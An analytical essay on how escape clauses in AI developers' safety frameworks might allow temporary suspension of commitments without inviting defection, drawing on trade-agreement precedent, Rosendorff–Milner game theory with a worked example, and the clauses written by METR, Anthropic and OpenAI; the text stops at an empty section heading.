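# Escape Clauses in AI Safety Commitments: How to Allow Suspension Without Inviting Defection

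## What escape clauses and AI safety commitments are

An escape clause lets a party to an agreement temporarily suspend a commitment, under stated conditions, while remaining bound by the agreement. Trade agreements have included such clauses since the 1940s. Since 2023, AI developers have promised in published policies to hold back dangerous models until safeguards are ready, and some of those policies have included escape clauses too.

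A promise with no way out can fail when circumstances change. The party that made it may find it harder to keep than to break, and break it, or a cautious party may foresee this and decline to promise anything. If the way out is easy, the party uses it whenever the promise becomes inconvenient, and the commitment stays on paper but no longer changes what anyone does. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, describes this problem for treaties and adds that states that would like to cooperate put less into complying when they expect their partners to back out later. Economists propose a way out that is somewhat burdensome to use. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that governments would invoke a clause all the time if using it carried no burden, and that under severe pressure they would abandon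 an agreement whose clause was too burdensome.

The most basic worry about escape clauses, according to Helfer, is that they let parties depart from a treaty just when compliance matters most. For an AI developer, that moment would probably come when it has finished a model with dangerous capabilities but not the model's safeguards, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

### How an escape clause differs from other ways out

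Rosendorff and Milner define an escape clause broadly, as any provision that lets a country suspend concessions it has negotiated without violating or abrogating the agreement. Helfer uses a stricter definition, in which the suspension is temporary and generally requires particular conditions and extraordinary circumstances. The stricter definition suits AI safety commitments better because it includes the return to the commitment.

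Suspension means setting a commitment aside for a time while its text stays in force. In December 1950 the United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats under the escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the postwar rules of trade. It compensated France and Italy, two of the exporting countries, and remained a full party to the treaty. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide to how governments have applied the clause, lists the case and records that the United States renegotiated the concession in June 1956, which turned the suspension into a permanent change of terms.

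An amendment changes the text of a commitment for the future. After a suspension, the old standard still applies and anyone can hold the party to it, but after an amendment there is no old standard to return to. GATT's escape clause has itself been amended once, according to the WTO. In 1954–55, governments agreed to replace the words "obligations or concessions" with "concessions or other obligations".

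Withdrawal means leaving the agreement altogether. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change on 4 November 2020 and was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023), far less time than many trade suspensions have lasted. It was still a withdrawal because during those days the country was not a party and owed the others nothing under the agreement.

A standing exception excludes certain cases from a promise from the outset. *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) reproduces an early draft under which nothing in the relevant chapter would prevent a member from taking certain measures "in time of war or other emergency". A government that relies on such a provision is not suspending an obligation, so it has none to resume later.

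Loose wording has much the same effect as an explicit escape clause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes an example. The risk policy of the AI company xAI outlines procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models, so xAI would not break a promise by leaving them unused.

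A party defects when it benefits from breaking a commitment while others keep theirs. It may do so openly, or it may disguise the breach as a legitimate use of any of these devices, for example by claiming an emergency that does not exist. Much of the difficulty in drafting an escape clause is distinguishing false claims of emergency from real ones, since a party files the same notice in either case.

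### The safeguard clause in trade law

The trade clause began as an American device for protecting domestic producers. The United States put the first detailed version into its trade agreement with Mexico, signed on 23 December 1942. When the law authorising such agreements came up for renewal in 1945, Congress pressed President Truman to include an escape clause in all future ones (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*). Truman made this mandatory in Executive Order 9832 of 25 February 1947. His accompanying statement, quoted in the United States Tariff Commission's *Operation of the Trade Agreements Program* (1949), said the aim was to make "assurance doubly sure that American interests will be properly safeguarded". That October, 23 countries signed the final act of the GATT negotiations in Geneva, and the treaty included very similar language as Article XIX. This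 history fits the claim that escape clauses help governments make commitments in the first place, since the executive kept cutting tariffs and Congress got a safeguard for domestic producers.

Article XIX permits a safeguard measure, a temporary restriction on imports of a particular product. The importing country may suspend its obligation or withdraw its tariff concession on that product while remaining in the treaty. The clause has four parts: a trigger, a procedure, compensation and a time limit. The WTO's 1994 *Agreement on Safeguards* spelled these out and tightened them. The trigger, meaning the facts that a country must show, is a surge of imports that causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. Article XIX adds that the surge must result from unforeseen developments and from the country's own obligations under the treaty. The procedure consists of a public investigation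 with published findings, notice to the other members, and consultation with the exporting countries. The importing country owes those exporters compensation, and if the two sides cannot agree on it, the exporters may suspend equivalent concessions in return. The 1947 text let a measure last as long as necessary, but the 1994 agreement set a limit of four years, extendable to eight in all for most members. The WTO's list of measures as of the start of 1995 gives no end date for restrictions that Germany placed on coal imports in September 1958, which shows why negotiators wanted a fixed limit.

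### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

In AI, the closest equivalent to a tariff concession is a promise in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By December 2025, eleven more companies had followed: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

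Most frameworks follow the same sequence. The developer first names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. It tests its models, typically during training and before and after release, to see whether they are approaching a threshold. For each threshold, it sets out protections against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can do with the model. Finally, it states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready.

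That last step turns a description of good practice into an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a given capability, given safeguards will be in place, even if that means delay. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches one of the "High" thresholds if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

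The words "with delay if necessary" are the most demanding part of the commitment, and companies differ on them. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither. An escape clause is relevant only where a policy contains a halting condition, since a company that never promised to stop doesn't need an exception to continue. These counts date from December 2025 and include a version of Anthropic's policy that had a pause commitment with an escape clause in a footnote. The version that replaced it, released on 24 February 2026, has neither.

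AI developers also have different reasons for suspending a promise than governments do in trade. A government imposes a safeguard measure because the promise is hurting a domestic industry, while a developer is more likely to suspend its promise because a rival has made no such promise or has stopped keeping one. Whether the developer should be free to do so depends partly on whom it made the promise to.

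### One company's policy, a shared pledge and an agreement between states

A company's own policy is not an agreement with another party, so the company can amend it alone, as Anthropic did in 2026. If the company breaks the policy, members of the public who bear the added risk have the most serious complaint, though most of them will never have read the document. Employees who took a job and customers who chose a supplier because of the policy could also fairly say that the company misled them. Rivals have a weaker complaint, but it has some basis. Williams and Freund observe that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that others will treat its revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

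California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaching a framework may now violate state law. But the legally binding framework need not be the developer's best-known one. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its duties under the law.

Evidence from human rights treaties suggests that an escape clause can still be useful when the main check on its use is domestic. Several of these treaties let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss studied the use of these clauses between 1976 and 2007. According to Helfer's summary, the governments most likely to invoke them were stable democracies with strong courts and attentive voters, and they generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak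 and voters could not easily remove their leaders, governments had little need of the clause. Those that did use it tended to omit these details and keep the suspension going for years. Companies are not states, but the finding suggests asking of any company clause who inside the company, or in the jurisdiction that regulates it, could challenge a false claim of emergency.

Companies can also make safety commitments jointly. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed; four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish thresholds at which it would judge a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The signatories were to release details of their thresholds before a summit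 in France in early 2025.

Breaking such a pledge wrongs the public, as before, but also the signatories that kept their word and bore the expense. It embarrasses the governments that endorsed it, too. None of them has much recourse. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute among the original signatories, but none of the five appears on METR's list of companies with a published framework in December 2025, well after the deadline. Suspending the commitment under a carefully drafted clause would have been more candid than publishing nothing.

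Lawyers designed the escape clause for agreements between states. Each government owes its obligations to the other governments, which can act on a breach. Under the WTO's rules, an exporting country can demand consultations, seek compensation, suspend its own concessions or bring a formal dispute. The losses from a wrongful trade restriction also fall largely on identifiable exporters, whose governments have strong reason to complain on their behalf. Harm from a dangerous AI model, however, could spread to countries that never joined the agreement and would have no part in the consultations.

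In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation and dialogue on AI, but the promise to stop came from companies on the same day.

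## Why a costly way out can keep an agreement alive

No court could have forced the companies at Seoul to keep their commitments. Governments that sign trade treaties are in nearly the same position, since no higher authority can compel them to hold tariffs down. Such an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that the parties keep it because they would lose more in future cooperation than they would gain by breaking it.

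A government's gain from breaching an agreement varies over time. It may be content with low tariffs for nine years and then, in the tenth, face an industry angry enough to bring it down. If the gain from a breach exceeds the value of all future cooperation even once, the government breaches, its partners respond, and the agreement ends, although everyone might have wanted it back a year later. Rosendorff and Milner worked out what happens if the government may instead break the rule temporarily and accept a penalty for doing so.

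### Rosendorff and Milner's model

Two countries trade one good, and each country has a single firm that makes it. Each government cares about its consumers, its tariff revenue and its own firm's profits, and the weight it gives to profits depends on how much political pressure the firm can exert. A trade barrier at home raises the firm's profits, and a barrier abroad lowers them. In any single period the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by protecting its market whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both protect than when neither does.

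The game repeats, and the pressure changes each period. A price shock, a new technology or a shift in political alliances can give the firm more or less influence. When a government chooses its trade barrier, it knows how much pressure it faces but not how much the other government faces, and neither can foresee the pressure in later periods.

The textbook way to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to threaten to stop cooperating for good after the first breach. This works only if the threatened loss outweighs the largest temptation that could arise. Rosendorff and Milner add another option, in which a government may protect its market for one period if it visibly pays a penalty that both sides agreed in advance. Its partner does not retaliate, because it may want the same leeway later, and both return to low trade barriers in the next period. The penalty is the price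 of escape, meaning everything a party must give up or do to use the clause.

Each government then compares its gain from protection with the price, and keeps its barriers low if the gain is smaller. If the gain is larger, it pays and raises its barriers, as long as the price is below the ceiling at which it would be indifferent between paying to stay in and leaving for good. Above that ceiling, a government under severe pressure breaches the agreement, and the agreement ends.

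A workable price therefore has to satisfy two conditions, which fit on one line:

b < k ≤ δV

Here k is the price and b is what a party gains from a breach in an ordinary period. V is the value of continued cooperation from the next period on, over and above having no agreement. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that converts next period's benefits into today's. In words, the price must exceed the ordinary gain from breach, or the parties will use the clause all the time, and it must not exceed the discounted value of continued cooperation, or they will leave instead of paying. (The price must also be lower than the gain in a severe period, or nobody would ever use the clause.)

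The two countries negotiate the price of using the escape clause before the game begins. Rosendorff and Milner assume that the countries are identical, so both want the price that makes the agreement most valuable. They expect unequal countries to disagree, because a government that lobbies can easily capture would prefer a lower price than one that is harder to capture. AI developers would probably divide similarly, with a well-funded company that has a comfortable lead favouring a higher price than a company whose survival depends on its next release.

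A party pays the penalty because its partner would otherwise treat the protection as a breach and stop cooperating, so nobody has to force the party to pay. An international institution only has to check that the party has paid and tell the others.

According to Rosendorff and Milner, the clause also makes an agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the harder each side bargains over its terms, because it will be bound by them for longer. If a party can later suspend a term that turns out badly, it has less reason to hold out for better terms at the start.

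### A worked example

To illustrate the two conditions with invented numbers, suppose two parties each earn 3 per period when both keep the agreement. Protection adds 3 to a party's own payoff in an ordinary period and 12 in a severe one, and lowers the partner's by 6. Each party has a one-in-ten chance of a severe period, independently of the other. The discount factor is 0.8, and an outright breach ends cooperation for good. For AI developers, protection would mean releasing a model without the promised safeguards, and a severe period might be one in which a rival's release threatens the developer's position.

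| What the two parties do | Party's payoff, ordinary period | Party's payoff, severe period |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Only this party protects | 6 | 15 |
| Only the partner protects | −3 | −3 |
| Both protect | 0 | 9 |

In an ordinary period, protection is wasteful because one party gains 3 and the other loses 6. In a severe period, the gain of 12 exceeds the loss, so allowing protection would leave the parties better off overall. The ideal agreement would permit protection only in severe periods, but each party knows only its own pressure.

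Without an agreement, both parties protect all the time. The average gain from a party's own protection is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.9, so each earns 3 + 3.9 − 6 = 0.9 a period. All later values are relative to this baseline.

**A rigid agreement.** If both parties always kept their word, each would earn 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 a period above the baseline, or 2.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 10.5 in total. Seen from the period before, that is worth 0.8 × 10.5 = 8.4, which is less than the 12 that a party can gain in a severe period. So the agreement lasts only until one of them has a severe period. While it lasts, a party expects to earn 3 + 0.1 × 12 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.6 a period, which is 2.7 above the baseline. The chance that neither party has a severe period is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value of the agreement is therefore

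V = 2.7 + 0.8 × 0.81 × V, which gives V = 2.7 ÷ 0.352 ≈ 7.7.

It lasts 1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.3 periods on average, counting the one in which it breaks down.

**A clause that is too cheap.** Suppose a party may protect whenever it pays its partner 2. Even the ordinary gain of 3 exceeds this payment, so both parties use the clause in every period. Their payments cancel out, and the agreement is worth 0. Neither party then has a reason to keep paying, because it has no cooperation left to lose. This is hollowing out, where parties use an escape clause so readily that the commitment no longer changes their behaviour.

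**A clause at a workable price.** At a price of 5, protection is not worth paying for in an ordinary period but is in a severe one. Each party expects to pay once in ten periods and to receive a payment once in ten, so the payments again cancel out on average. Each still earns 2.7 a period above the baseline, but now the agreement doesn't end:

V = 2.7 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 13.5.

A party in a severe period will pay up to 0.8 × 13.5 = 10.8 to stay in the agreement. Any price between 3 and 10.8 gives the same result. At a price of 11, the party would leave without paying, and the agreement would again be worth only 7.7.

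The figure of 13.5 holds in the best equilibrium, meaning the best pattern of behaviour in which neither party could gain by acting differently. There can also be a worse equilibrium, in which each party expects the other to walk out in its first severe period. Staying in is then worth only 0.8 × 0.9 × 7.7 ≈ 5.5, where 0.9 is the chance that the partner is not walking out at that moment. Neither party would then pay more than 5.5 to stay in, so at higher prices the clause works only if the parties trust each other to use it rather than walk out.

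**A price that nobody receives.** So far the payer has compensated its partner. In the formal part of Rosendorff and Milner's article the payer simply loses the penalty and the partner gets nothing, although their discussion draws heavily on trade compensation. In the example, each party then loses the price once in ten periods with nothing coming back:

V = (2.7 − 0.1k) ÷ 0.2 = 13.5 − 0.5k.

The condition for staying in becomes k ≤ 0.8 × (13.5 − 0.5k), which simplifies to k ≤ 7.7. The agreement is worth 11.5 when k is 4 and about 9.6 when k is 7.7, which is still more than the rigid agreement is worth.

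This version fits AI better, because a developer that suspends a safety commitment compensates nobody. The price would more likely be delay, extra work or unwelcome disclosure. Some of that could help others, for instance if the developer had to publish safety research, but most of it would be a pure loss. The workable range is therefore narrower than in trade, and any price beyond what deters ordinary use is wasted. Even so, aiming for exactly 3 would be unwise, because a price slightly too low loses the parties the whole agreement, while one slightly too high leaves them with the rigid agreement's 7.7. A price of 4 leaves each party only about half a point worse off than a price just above 3, which seems a small loss for the extra margin.

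### What the price is for

The penalty is necessary because the parties cannot see each other's circumstances. If both could tell when a period was severe, they could allow protection without penalty in those periods, forbid it in all others, and get the same 13.5.

In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) examined the case where each government privately learns how much political pressure it is under. The agreement sets a low maximum tariff for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times, and a government can use the higher one without giving anything up. Every government that wants a higher tariff then claims that times are exceptional, so the lower maximum has no effect and the agreement does no better than one with a single maximum.

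A payment to the trading partner solves this problem. If the payment rises with the pressure a government claims to be under, exaggeration becomes expensive. Bagwell and Staiger proved that sufficiently patient governments can then set the tariff that is jointly best for them at every level of pressure. A single fixed payment is cruder, since it only separates cases where escape is worth the price from cases where it isn't.

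Making suspension costly helps distinguish real emergencies from false claims. If a developer would lose more by suspending its commitment than it would gain by shipping sooner, it has no reason to claim an emergency just to ship sooner. Independent investigation can also expose false claims, though it adds expense, and limits on repeated suspensions can discourage them.

The legal theory of efficient breach gives a reason to choose one price within the workable range. *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* (1994) argues that a party breaks a contract when breach costs less than compliance, so breaches become rarer as the penalty rises. If the penalty equals the harm to the other side, a party breaches only when it gains more than its partner loses. In the example, that price would be 6, and it would still sort cases correctly if the pressure could take many values instead of two.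 Applying the same rule to AI would require estimating the harm that a missing safeguard does to the public, and the expected harm from a rare catastrophe is much harder to estimate than lost exports.

### Other explanations of escape clauses

Some economists and political scientists explain temporary departures from an agreement without assuming an agreed penalty. In *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990), tariffs are low in normal periods and rise by mutual consent when both sides can see that trade has surged. In the 1988 working-paper version, Bagwell and Staiger explain that a country secretly planning a higher tariff would gain more from it when trade is heavy, because the tariff would improve its terms on a larger volume of goods. The future loss from a breakdown doesn't depend on today's volume, so above some level of trade the temptation to cheat becomes too strong.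 The countries then raise their agreed tariff just enough to reduce the volume and remove the temptation. The more unusual the surge, the larger the increase tends to be. In *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, Bown and Crowley (2012) found American import policy between 1997 and 2006 consistent with this theory.

An AI agreement along these lines would relax a safeguard by a known amount when competition became intense, rather than suspend it. This would require a measure of competitive pressure that all parties accept. Trade statistics provide one for imports, but competitive pressure in AI is harder to measure because rivals' releases are public and their unreleased models are not.

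Downs and Rocke, in *Optimal Imperfection?*, explain the GATT's weak enforcement as a way to cope with interest groups whose demands for protection come and go. Governments that expect to give in occasionally don't want every lapse to end the treaty, so they choose a milder punishment. As Rosendorff and Milner describe Downs and Rocke's argument, each breach leads to retaliation for a limited number of periods, after which cooperation resumes, but this leniency makes the agreement less cooperative.

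Suppose that, in the worked example, a breach suspends cooperation for three periods instead of ending it. That is the shortest break that still deters protection in ordinary periods, and it makes the agreement worth about 9.8 to each party, compared with 7.7 for the rigid agreement. An escape clause with a price of 4 that nobody receives makes the agreement worth more, at 11.5, because only the party that escapes pays and the other commitments stay in force. With a price above about 7.3, however, the clause would be worth less than the three-period break, so drafters have to get the price roughly right.

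*Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts* (Horn, Maggi and Staiger, 2006) begins with how much work it takes to write an agreement. A perfect trade agreement would cover every policy that affects trade, including domestic taxes and subsidies, and would specify how each should change with circumstances. Every additional policy and circumstance takes time to negotiate. The WTO agreement took about eight years and is about 24,000 pages long, yet it is still very incomplete. Governments have spent over fifty years trying to limit subsidies and still have not agreed on a concise definition of a subsidy.

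Negotiators can save effort by making a term rigid, so that it applies whatever happens, or by leaving a policy to each government's discretion. In Horn and colleagues' model, the best agreement is complete when contracting costs nothing. As the cost rises, the best agreement becomes more rigid, more discretionary or both, until no agreement is worth writing.

They justify an escape clause on the grounds that the agreement fixes tariffs but leaves governments free to set domestic policy. When demand for imports is high, a government gains more by using domestic taxes or subsidies to push down the price it pays foreign suppliers. If the agreement lets it raise its tariff at such times, imports fall and the government is less tempted to evade the agreement through domestic policy.

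A similar problem could well arise in AI. A safety framework may state that a developer will halt at a certain capability threshold but let the company decide how hard to test and how to read the results. When a halt would be very expensive, the company has a strong reason to run weaker tests or interpret a borderline result generously. A lawful way to suspend the halt would reduce that temptation, and outsiders would notice an open suspension more easily than a weak test. That is perhaps the best argument for an escape clause in a company's own policy, since it doesn't depend on a trading partner who can retaliate.

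AI agreements can also be incomplete because the parties don't know everything that might happen. *Stable Agreements*, a paper on agreements made before advanced AI exists, calls this indeterminacy and distinguishes it from uncertainty, where the parties know the possibilities but not which will occur. Drafters can deal with uncertainty by listing the circumstances that justify suspension, but they can't list circumstances nobody has thought of. Attaching a cost to suspension helps because it doesn't require a list. Each party decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to justify the cost.

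In a 1991 passage that Rosendorff and Milner quote, the legal scholar Alan Sykes argued that self-interested officials who are unsure of the political consequences of a trade concession will make it more readily if they know they can escape it. On this view, a safeguard clause increases the number of promises governments make, even if they later use it for electoral reasons alone. Similarly, a company's board might accept a stricter halting condition if it knows that the company can suspend the condition in an emergency, though the argument does not guarantee that the board will reserve the clause for emergencies.

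### How the chance of exit affects the depth of an agreement

A way out also affects how much the parties promise. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements offer a larger reward for cheating and so need heavier punishment. In their example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can support a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

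A good record of compliance may therefore be weak evidence that an agreement changed anyone's behavior. Downs and colleagues compare treaties to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they have chosen easy pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign agreements they expect to keep without much enforcement. A developer that has never broken its safety framework, or never used its escape clause, may have promised only what it would have done anyway.

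Richardson and Stähler's *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) examines how deep an agreement should be when a party can leave it. In the paper's model, two countries agree on how much weight each country's policy should give to the other's welfare, from none to as much as its own. An international institution applies that weight over two periods. Circumstances change before the second period, and either country can leave if the agreement has become too burdensome. The countries know this when they choose the weight.

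Richardson and Stähler found that the possibility of exit lowers the best initial depth of cooperation. They also found that full cooperation is never optimal, because a slightly shallower agreement sacrifices almost none of the joint benefit but makes exit less likely. The countries still do better to accept some risk of exit, in return for deeper cooperation if both stay, than to make the agreement so shallow that neither would ever leave. When the risk of exit is already large, however, greater uncertainty may make deeper cooperation worthwhile.

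In their model, a country can only stay or leave. Rosendorff and Milner argue that allowing costly temporary suspension makes cooperation deeper as well as longer-lasting, because a party under pressure can accept the cost of suspending instead of leaving. If both results carry over to AI, developers who can escape a commitment only by rewriting or abandoning it will tend to write weaker commitments, and a suspension clause with a well-chosen cost would let them promise more. Neither paper tests this on companies, and a company that can amend its policy whenever it likes may see no reason to accept a cost for suspending it.

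### The assumptions behind the result

An escape clause can sustain cooperation only if the parties value the future enough. In the worked example, no price works if the discount factor falls below about 0.53, because the loss of future cooperation no longer outweighs even the ordinary gain of 3. A rigid agreement fails below about 0.62, so the clause helps parties that are somewhat impatient. Rosendorff and Milner make a stronger claim, that some price will sustain cooperation for any discount factor. Their proof appears to mistakenly compare the value of cooperation from the next period on, not discounted to the present, with a discounted value of breakdown. The main result still holds for parties that are patient enough, but AI developers may not be. A company that expects the next two years to decide the race has little reason to care about cooperation after that.

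An escape clause also suits a sudden emergency much better than a lasting change in conditions, and competition between AI developers may turn out to be a lasting change. If severe pressure on one party in the example became permanent, that party would have to pay the price in every period to stay in the agreement. If the price goes to the partner, the most the party would pay then falls from 10.8 to about 4.7. Lasting pressure can also distort behaviour. Bagwell (2009), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements and Private Information*, found that a government may keep its tariff higher than it would like, because a low one would reveal that it is weak and unlikely to retaliate effectively.

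Rosendorff and Milner assume that pressure strikes the two countries independently, but they say this is only for convenience. The example supports them, because the clause with compensation stays ahead even if severe periods always hit both parties together. It is still worth 13.5, while the rigid agreement improves from 7.7 to 9.6 because fewer periods put it at risk. The model leaves out any pressure that one party's escape creates for the other.

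The partner has to be able to see the payment, and it has to stop cooperating if it doesn't see one. A developer that suspends its own policy has no treaty partner to do this. Regulators, customers or employees would have to do it instead, and it is far from clear that they would end a valuable relationship over a missed payment.

Finally, the model counts only the parties' own gains and losses. In the example, a suspension in a severe period gives one party a gain of 12 and the other a loss of 6, for a joint gain of 6. If the suspension exposes outsiders to an expected harm of more than 6, it does more harm than good, even though both parties agreed to allow it and the one that used it paid in full. The clause may still be better for outsiders than a rigid agreement, because if a rigid agreement broke down, both parties would release models without the promised safeguards in every period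 instead of one in ten.

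## The escape clauses AI companies have written, and what became of them

METR proposed an escape clause for AI developers in September 2023, in the same post that introduced the idea of safety frameworks. It warned that if cautious developers slowed down to avoid risks while incautious ones carried on as fast as they could, the frameworks might fail to reduce risk or even increase it. It therefore suggested that developers write some flexibility into their frameworks.

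### The first proposals

Under METR's wording, a developer could in some circumstances continue scaling (training ever more capable models) after its own policy required it to stop. It had to believe that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks, and to have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It also had to be clear that AI systems, including the developer's own, posed an immediate catastrophic risk, not just a hypothetical future one. The developer would tell its employees, its board and government authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Meanwhile it would keep testing its models and working with governments on limits that applied to every developer.

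METR's escape clause would discourage false claims of emergency, mainly because the developer would have to tell a government that its product could soon contribute to a catastrophe. By admitting this, the developer would invite the government to step in, and it would also have to explain itself to customers and investors. Few companies would do that just to release a model a few months sooner. However, METR did not require the developer to tell the public, and it did not suggest when or how the developer should return to its commitment.

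Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original proposal, sketched a looser clause in a 2024 report on if-then commitments. Under it, a developer might stop following its commitments if a company that did not follow them was close to building more capable models. The developer could do this to avoid falling behind, even if no one's models were dangerous yet, and would not have to explain its decision. Stopping is also closer to withdrawing from the commitments than to suspending them. Karnofsky probably did not intend the sentence as a finished clause, since he offered it as an illustration and referred readers to METR for more detailed language.

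### Anthropic's two clauses

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a very narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote in part. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. The justification was that a more capable model could help avert the catastrophe. The clause would not have covered competition from a commercial rival with mediocre safeguards.

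Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024, in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The text appears in version 2.2 (2025). The clause allowed the company to escape its own safeguards, which it grouped into numbered standards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons required ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. More capable models would require ASL-4, which includes security against theft by states.

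If Anthropic could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If even those were impossible, it promised to replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, to delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the strongest restrictions rarely, but these were unusually concrete promises for a company to make about its main product.

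Anthropic put its escape clause in footnote 17. The clause applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", it might lower the safeguards it required of itself. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making a case to the US government for regulation.

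This reasoning relies on competitor-relative marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a world that already contains rivals' models and their safeguards. Anthropic inferred from the rival's conduct that its own added risk would be small, and did not promise to show this before lowering its safeguards. The inference may be true if the rival's model is freely available and just as capable, since anyone who wanted to misuse a model could already use the rival's. It is much less likely to be true if the rival's model is still in training or if Anthropic's is more capable. It is also doubtful for risks that come from the model's own behaviour, because a second misaligned model could cause harm in addition to the first.

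The footnote also set no lower limit on the reduced safeguards and no condition for restoring them. Anthropic attached it to the rule for changing the policy. Under that rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. It is therefore unclear whether footnote 17 described a suspension or gave advance notice of the circumstances in which Anthropic would amend the policy.

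Another weakness was that the clause could help only a developer that was behind or roughly level. If Anthropic reached a threshold first and nobody else was close, the full obligation to pause would apply when Anthropic had the most ground to lose.

### OpenAI's clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) has a section on what OpenAI may do if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability. It must first assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

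OpenAI's clause is tighter than Anthropic's footnote in several respects. OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast. The adjustment is confined to one area, so a rival's carelessness about biological weapons would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, but if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet this condition. The condition about overall risk would then be nearly the only limit left, and OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

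The clause covers Critical capabilities as well as High ones. So on a plain reading, a rival's conduct could also loosen OpenAI's promise to halt development at a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On its own, the statement sounds like permission to match a competitor's weaker safeguards. The conditions in the full clause answer part of this criticism, but they differ from METR's proposal. METR's clause requires a developer to admit that its scaling is unsafe, while OpenAI's requires it to declare that overall risk has not meaningfully risen, which is a much more comfortable statement to publish.

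OpenAI may be able to take rivals into account without invoking the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards for each release are sufficient. OpenAI says the group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards as sufficient if a dangerous rival model is already available. OpenAI could then say that it had met its ordinary standard, and the duty to announce an adjustment might never arise. OpenAI does not explain in its framework how this assessment relates to the escape clause.

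On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the new document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The rule itself makes no exception for what rivals do. If OpenAI ever used the escape clause in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, it would still have to satisfy this rule, though it would also judge what level of risk is acceptable.

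### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

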